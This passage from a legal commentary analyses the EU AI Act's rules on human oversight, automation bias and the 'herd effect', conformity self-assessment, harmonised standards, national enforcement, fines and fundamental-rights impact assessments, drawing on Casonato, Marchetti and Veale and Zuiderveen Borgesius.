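His warning draws on *Justice digitale* (2018), by the French jurist Antoine Garapon and the philosopher Jean Lassègue. They describe an "effet moutonnier" (herd effect) in courts that use predictive software. The software encourages conformity, so judges who think a case calls for a different result need more independence of mind to do their job. Casonato extends the idea to anyone who supervises an AI system. He asks who would accept personal responsibility for rejecting a result that most people regard as exact and impartial. If nobody would, the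 machine has in effect "captured" the decision, and the supervisor's approval is a formality.

The herd effect differs from automation bias, though Casonato treats them together. A supervisor with automation bias fails to notice the system's error. Under the herd effect, the supervisor may notice it but approve the result anyway because disagreeing is risky. Warnings and training can help with automation bias, while the herd effect depends more on who is blamed.

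Workload alone can make human oversight ineffective. Suppose a benefits agency gives a caseworker 200 automated refusals to review in an eight-hour day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each. Checking payslips and bank statements properly takes 15 minutes, so she could complete only 32 reviews. If 5 per cent of the refusals are wrong, ten of the 200 people should have received money, and by checking 32 files at random she would reach fewer than two of them on average. If each override also needs a written justification that takes 20 minutes, writing it takes up the time allotted to eight other files.

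Even if this caseworker had everything on the Article 14 list, so that she understood the software, knew about automation bias, read the scores correctly, and had an override key and a stop button, she would still approve most files unread. Article 14 dealt mainly with the design of the system, and Article 29 let users decide how to organise their resources for oversight. The draft set no limit on her caseload. Casonato's argument is otherwise persuasive, but his discussion of skill, courage and responsibility leaves an important gap by not mentioning time.

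The Court of Justice has since dealt with a similar problem in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. A German credit agency argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks took the decisions. According to the national court, a low score led to refusal of a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A decision can therefore still fall under Article 22 when a human signs it. The same reasoning might apply to the caseworker's agency if its staff nearly always follow the software, but this is less certain because the Court was closing a gap in protection between two separate companies.

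### Do reviewers correct the machine?

Casonato offered no experimental evidence for the herd effect, but later studies give his concern some support. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a system that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow both, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the study identified a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation. The experiment involved no real applicants, and professionals might take more care when someone's job or loan is at stake, or less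 care when they have a heavy workload.

A smaller trial bears more directly on training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored about 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for those who received correct advice. The training therefore did not make doctors immune to bad advice, though the trial cannot show how much it helped because there was no untrained group.

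Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act relies too heavily on providers to make supervisors aware of automation bias, even though a system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias. They want technical standards to draw on research into how people work with AI, and they want both providers and deployers to be accountable. For the benefits agency, that would mean examining the caseload as well as the warning on the screen.

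### Training behind the law

Casonato concluded that even a detailed article would not be enough to turn "law in the book" into "law in action". He called for widespread training in the potential and risks of AI, and for attention to professional ethics, so that supervisors could depart from a machine's result responsibly and without fear. The proposal contained no general duty to train staff.

Article 4 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. The 2026 amendment weakened this duty. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The law firm Osborne Clarke shows the old and new versions together in its marked-up text, *Amendments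 made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In the amendment's recitals, the European Union cited the burden on smaller firms and said that strict obligations did not suit every organisation. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

The change is a step away from what Casonato wanted, but it affects high-risk systems less than others. The amendment did not alter Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Authority responds to the herd effect better than training alone, because a caseworker with clear power to overrule the software has less to fear from doing so. Support could reasonably include enough time, although the Act sets no minimum and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Until Article 26 applies to Annex III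 systems in December 2027, only the Act's weaker general duty supports the people who oversee them.

Providers of AI in regulated products may also face lighter requirements. The amendment requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where product laws already give equal or better protection. The Commission may then limit the Act's requirements for those products, including the ones on transparency and human oversight, provided that overall protection does not fall.

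### The rights Casonato proposed in 2023

By 2023 Casonato was more pessimistic about oversight. He doubted that many public officials had the skills to interpret systems that even their designers did not understand, or would take on the burden of justifying why they departed from a system's result. A supervisor who overrode the system would need technical knowledge, strong motivation and a willingness to take personal risks. People affected by AI would therefore need what he called, with some irony, a "right to the hero". He saw Parliament's amendments, which required that supervisors have AI literacy, support and authority, as an attempt to strengthen their position.

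The right to a human in the loop was the first of four new rights in the paper. The second, a right to discontinuity, concerns profiling based on a person's past choices. Casonato feared that recommendations for films, holidays or political news would confine people to what they already liked, and he wanted them to be able to "step out of the bubble". The EU's Digital Services Act already provides part of this right by requiring the largest platforms to offer the option of recommendations without profiling.

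The third was a right to live in an environment that remains centred on humans, even as cities and homes fill with sensors that help machines work. He did not say who would have to uphold this right or how a court would recognise a breach, so it is closer to a principle for planners than to an enforceable right.

Casonato also proposed a right to AI, which would let people demand its use where it brings large benefits at low risk, as he thought it could in medical diagnosis. He suggested inverting Article 22 to create a right to a decision based on automated processing "in conjunction with human involvement", and linked this to the right to share in scientific advancement in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. His proposal shows that he didn't want human control out of distrust of machines, but it also makes that control harder to argue for. If a system made fewer mistakes alone than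 with a doctor who sometimes overruled it, accuracy would be a reason to remove the doctor. Casonato would then have to rely on the view he reported in 2021, that some decisions need a person who answers for them.

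## Self-assessment, public supervision and penalties

The duties on data, transparency and human oversight are only useful if somebody checks that providers fulfil them. For most uses listed in Annex III, the proposal had providers check their own systems before sale, and public authorities became involved afterwards. Marchetti, who wrote this part of the commentary, gets the outline right, but some safeguards were weaker than her main text suggests.

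### Six steps to the European market

The Commission modelled the procedure on CE marking, by which manufacturers of toys, lifts and many other goods declare that a product meets EU rules. A company selling software that ranks job applicants would have gone through six steps:

1. It designs the system to meet the high-risk requirements and writes the technical documentation.
2. It carries out the conformity assessment, comparing its quality management, documentation and monitoring plan with the requirements.
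3. It signs a declaration of conformity and so takes responsibility for the result.
4. It adds the CE mark, which lets it sell the software throughout the EU and in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.
5. It enters the system in a public EU database.
6. After the sale it collects data on how the system performs, corrects faults and reports breaches to the national authority.

A substantial change to the software would have required a new assessment. But as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out, changes that a learning system made within limits the provider had set in advance would not have counted as substantial.

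No public official had to examine the software before it went on sale. Marchetti contrasts this with medicines and genetically modified products, which also carry significant risks but cannot be sold without authorisation from a national or European authority. She writes that authorisation gives more certainty that a product is safe, but has considerable administrative costs. CE marking makes it easier to enter the market and makes companies responsible for safety. She also notes that whoever assesses the product has an interest in selling it. She does not say that AI should have followed the model for medicines.

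There is a good case for self-assessment. According to the 2008 EU decision behind modern CE marking, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius quote, a manufacturer with "detailed knowledge of the design and production process" is best placed to assess the product. Software also changes more often than medicines do, so an authority would have to keep approving new versions or let companies sell versions it had never seen. The European Commission wanted to avoid disproportionately raising the cost of bringing AI to market, and public authorisation would probably have favoured large companies that could afford to wait.

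The argument works better for lifts than for recruitment software. When a lift fails, people notice, so the manufacturer has a strong commercial reason to prevent failures. If software wrongly marks down applicants who took parental leave, the rejected applicants see only a standard refusal, and the employer may be satisfied with the people it hired. Yet the proposal provided more outside scrutiny for lifts. AI in regulated products would generally go through an independent check under the law covering that product, while providers of most Annex III systems, whose main risk is to fundamental rights, would assess their own systems.

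### The exception for biometric systems

Marchetti presents biometric identification as an exception that limits the reliance on self-assessment. She writes in the main text that independent organisations must assess these systems. The proposal called these organisations notified bodies because the member state that designates them notifies the Commission. They are typically private certification firms, such as Germany's TÜV groups, and the provider chooses which one to use.

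Her footnote 48 greatly weakens the exception. A provider of a biometric system could choose self-assessment ("internal control") if it applied harmonised standards or, where they existed, common specifications. Harmonised standards are technical standards from European standards bodies, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirement it covers. Common specifications are the Commission's substitute for them. The Commission hoped to have standards ready before the law applied, so Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that notified bodies set up specifically for the AI law might never be needed. A reader who skips the footnote would think that facial recognition always had an independent check.

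Marchetti's second reassurance is that the Commission could revise the assessment procedures if they worked badly. The proposal would have let the Commission require third-party assessment for the other seven areas of Annex III by delegated act, after considering how well internal control was preventing harm and whether notified bodies had enough capacity. Both considerations favour keeping self-assessment, since it produces little independent evidence of its own failures, and certification firms have no reason to hire experts in recruitment software while providers don't have to use their services.

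The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page summarising the provision, explains that the Act, as adopted in 2024, keeps the choice for biometric systems. Providers in the other seven areas still assess their own systems. Unless a system profiles people, they may also decide that it is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A provider that claims this exemption must still document its reasons and register the system.

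### Who writes the standards

Marchetti mentions harmonised standards but does not discuss who writes them, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius regard as one of the most important questions about the draft. The Commission intended to give the task to CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations that the proposal never named. Providers could in theory interpret the law for themselves, but following a standard is cheaper and safer, so Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected the real rule-making to happen in the standards committees.

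Critics had three main objections to relying on harmonised standards. Consumer groups lack the money and experience to help set them, and many of the communities that AI affects have never dealt with a standards body. The European Parliament has no binding veto over the results. Standards cost a few hundred euros each, so people may have to pay to read the rules that protect them. The Court of Justice weakened the last objection in March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), when it held that harmonised standards for toys form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them.

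A safety standard for toys can specify how much of a chemical a child may safely touch, but a standard on discrimination in recruitment software would have to set an acceptable difference between men's and women's scores, which is as much a political decision as a technical one. Marchetti's concern about open terms applies here too. A standard would make the law more uniform across the Union, but engineers and company representatives might decide what those terms mean.

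The Commission expected the first standards in 2024 or 2025. Their delay was one of the reasons for the 2026 postponement. Providers of biometric systems can choose internal control only if they have standards or common specifications to follow. If neither is available by December 2027, these providers will have to use notified bodies, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought might never be needed.

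### National authorities and an advisory board

The proposal left enforcement to the member states, which Marchetti recognises as the EU's traditional model of indirect administration. Each state would designate a supervisory authority, and a state that wanted several would have to explain why. Staff would have to understand AI, data, fundamental rights, safety risks and the relevant law. Marchetti finds this requirement significant because the EU was shaping the internal organisation of national administrations, which states had long regarded as their own business.

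The requirement was ambitious given how few staff were expected to enforce it. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, the Commission estimated that enforcing the whole law would take between one and 25 extra full-time staff in each member state, which they called "dangerously optimistic". Larger data protection authorities employ hundreds. The new supervisors would depend mainly on reports from users and providers, so the companies that had assessed their own systems before sale would also be a main source of information about later problems.

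An authority that found a breach could order the provider to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It then had to inform the Commission and the other states. If nobody objected within three months, every state had to take corresponding measures. If somebody objected, the Commission had nine months from the notification to decide whether the measure was justified, and its decision bound every state. Marchetti explains this procedure in a footnote, although it partly answers her own worry about uneven application. The procedure begins only when one authority acts, so it cannot help where every authority overlooks the same system.

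The European Artificial Intelligence Board consisted of the heads of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, and the Commission chaired it. It could issue opinions, recommendations and guidance, including on fines, but could not overrule a national authority. Marchetti still considered its advice fundamental to keeping the system coherent.

She also discusses appeals against notified bodies' decisions, which the proposal opened to anyone with a legitimate interest. She infers from the English word "appeal" that the review would fully cover a decision's merits, not only its legality. That word is weak evidence, since the article left the procedure to member states. The right was also of little use for most Annex III systems, because providers assessed these systems themselves and there was no notified body's decision to appeal.

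The Act gives more power to the Commission, whose AI Office directly supervises providers of general-purpose models. Marchetti's chapter on the EU administration's own use of AI, *European Union* (2026), emphasises the Act's requirement that national authorities work "independently, impartially and without bias". Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had complained that the proposal did not guarantee independence from government. In practice the change may be smaller than it looks, since Italy gave the main roles to its government agencies for digital administration and cybersecurity. States had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, but some were late.

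### What the public database would show

Marchetti welcomed the proposed database of high-risk AI systems because it would let the public as well as the authorities see which systems were in circulation. She urged the EU to build it quickly and not repeat its "inescusabile inerzia" (inexcusable inertia) over a database for clinical trials. But she found it unclear whether registration would make public all of the provider's documentation or only the declaration of conformity and the notified body's number.

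Annex VIII of the proposal had already answered Marchetti's question about what the database would contain, and neither of her alternatives was correct. Providers had to register their identity, the system's purpose, the states where it was available, the declaration of conformity and the electronic instructions for use. The instructions made the database more informative than she feared, because they had to include the system's tested accuracy and known risks. The technical documentation, which described the training data and design choices, stayed with the provider and the bodies that checked it. Providers of systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control did not have to publish the instructions, although the people affected by these systems are often the least able to find out about them by other means.

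The more serious gap was the lack of information about users. A journalist could have learned that a company sold benefits software in Italy, but not which agencies had bought it. The Act partly closes this gap by requiring public authorities to register their own use of most Annex III systems. Police and migration authorities supply less information and register in a section that the public cannot see. The civil liberties organisation Statewatch marks the items that do not apply to them in *Annex II*, its annotated copy of the registration list. The rules that decide which systems with listed uses are high-risk begin to apply only in December 2027, so the database cannot be complete before then.

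### Fines for companies and public bodies

The proposal set maximum fines both as a fixed sum and as a share of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Marchetti gives the figures but does not say which one applies. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the higher one does. The table shows the maximum fines for a company with a turnover of €2 billion and compares the proposal with Article 99 of the Act.

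| Breach | Proposal | Maximum at €2bn turnover | Act | Maximum at €2bn turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €30m or 6% | €120m | €35m or 7% | €140m |
| Data quality and governance | €30m or 6% | €120m | €15m or 3% | €60m |
| Most other duties | €20m or 4% | €80m | €15m or 3% | €60m |
| Misleading information to authorities | €10m or 2% | €40m | €7.5m or 1% | €20m |

The legislators raised the maximum fine for prohibited practices and lowered the others. The largest cut was for poor training data, which the Commission had placed in the same tier as prohibited practices. The Act also protects small and medium-sized firms by capping their fines at the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover. A firm with a turnover of €10 million would have faced a fine of up to €30 million under the proposal, but its maximum under the Act is €700,000.

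Marchetti's summary is imprecise in two places. The lowest tier of fines covered false or incomplete answers to authorities and notified bodies. She describes it as covering breaches of providers' duties to inform, which could suggest that it applied to a chatbot that failed to disclose it was a machine. The chatbot's provider would have faced the €20 million tier. The proposal also listed the offender's size and market share among the factors for setting a fine, whereas Marchetti lists the size of the market.

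For the EU's own institutions, the proposal capped fines at €500,000 for prohibited practices and the kind of data breaches shown in the table, and at €250,000 for other failures. The Act tripled these caps to €1.5 million and €750,000. Under both texts, national governments decide whether and to what extent to fine their own public authorities, so a state could exempt its benefits agency from fines.

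### Public bodies as providers and users

In his section on whom the law binds, Casonato observes that the proposal applied the same duties and safeguards to public and private bodies, even though public authorities normally work under a different legal regime from companies. A ministry had a provider's duties if it built a system and a user's duties if it bought one. He does not say whether he approves. The advantage of this rule was that an authority could not escape its duties by buying a system from a contractor. But a public authority usually has to give reasons for its decisions and defend them in court, and product rules that suit a private employer do not ensure either.

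Marchetti has since focused on this subject. In the abstract of *Pubblica amministrazione e intelligenza artificiale* (Marchetti 2026), an article subtitled with the question of whether the AI Act is enough, she lists the values at stake as transparency, the duty to give reasons, equality and access to a court. She considers how the Act relates to the safeguards in national administrative law and what national legislators might add. In her chapter on the EU, she notes that the Act treats AI as a potentially risky product and provides no general framework for automated administrative decisions. She also raises a problem that the 2021 commentary discussed from only one side. An official may be liable for harm after either rejecting or following a system's advice, and the rules on responsibility will affect which risk the official prefers.

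Marchetti and Rangone (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale e PA*, draw on questionnaires and focus groups with Italian administrations, which they found were proceeding "in ordine sparso" (in no common order). The social security institute, the tax agency and the Bank of Italy were well ahead, while the ministries had moved more slowly. Most authorities kept to chatbots, data analysis and preparatory work, and seemed so far to avoid machine learning for decisions about individuals.

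Preparatory work can still determine the result. In her part of the paper, Rangone gives the example of software that helps establish an asylum seeker's country of origin. A mistake could deprive the person of protection, yet the authority might classify the tool as preparatory and so outside the high-risk rules. Marchetti argues that an authority should give up a machine-learning system if its opacity would unacceptably weaken the duty to give reasons. For benefits, she would allow automation only with transparent and extremely accurate systems. She cites about 26,000 Dutch families whom the tax authorities falsely accused of fraud between 2005 and 2019. Her footnote attributes this to SyRI, a separate fraud-detection system. The families were in fact victims of the childcare benefits scandal, which supports her point equally well.

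National law can fill some of the gaps. Italy's 2025 law on AI requires public administrations to tell people how their AI works and to keep its use traceable, and Marchetti applies this even to preparatory tools. Administrations must do this with their existing staff and money. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also warned in 2021 that the proposed regulation could override stricter national rules on systems outside the high-risk group, including French rules on transparency in public-sector algorithms, because it was meant to harmonise the market for all AI systems. If they were right, the answer to Marchetti's question depends partly on how much the Act allows national legislators to do.

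### Complaints and impact assessments

The commentary examines how authorities would supervise providers but not how an affected person could trigger that supervision. Casonato wanted people to know the basic logic of a decision, but neither he nor Marchetti called for a right to complain to the authority or for users to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before deploying it.

Other critics did ask for a complaint route in 2021. In a joint opinion that June, before the commentary's final version, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called the absence of affected individuals from the draft a "blind spot". Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that without complaints nobody would put pressure on a passive regulator, and noted that complaints had produced much of the important case law on data protection. They suggested the EU's timber rules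 as a modest model, under which authorities should try to investigate substantiated concerns from outside groups. On 30 November, two months after the commentary's final version, more than a hundred civil society organisations coordinated by European Digital Rights called for both a complaint route and mandatory impact assessments.

Article 85 of the Act now lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems. The complainant does not have to be personally affected, so a consumer group can complain. But under the general product surveillance rules that apply to these complaints, the authority only has to take them into account in its work. Data protection law is stronger because a person can go to court if the data protection authority does not deal with their complaint. Marchetti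 observes that the Act has no specific remedy against a decision made with AI, so someone refused benefits would still have to challenge the refusal under ordinary administrative law.

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms could result, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how they will handle complaints. They then report the results to the authority. Marchetti says that only public bodies and private providers of public services have this duty, but the duty also covers companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Private employers are generally exempt, even though recruitment software is high-risk.

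This article requires more of public authorities than of most companies, a move away from the equal treatment that Casonato had noted. In carrying out the assessment, a benefits agency could notice that one caseworker cannot properly review 200 refusals a day. The Act does not require the supervisory authority to approve the assessment before the agency starts using the system, so this too is largely self-assessment.
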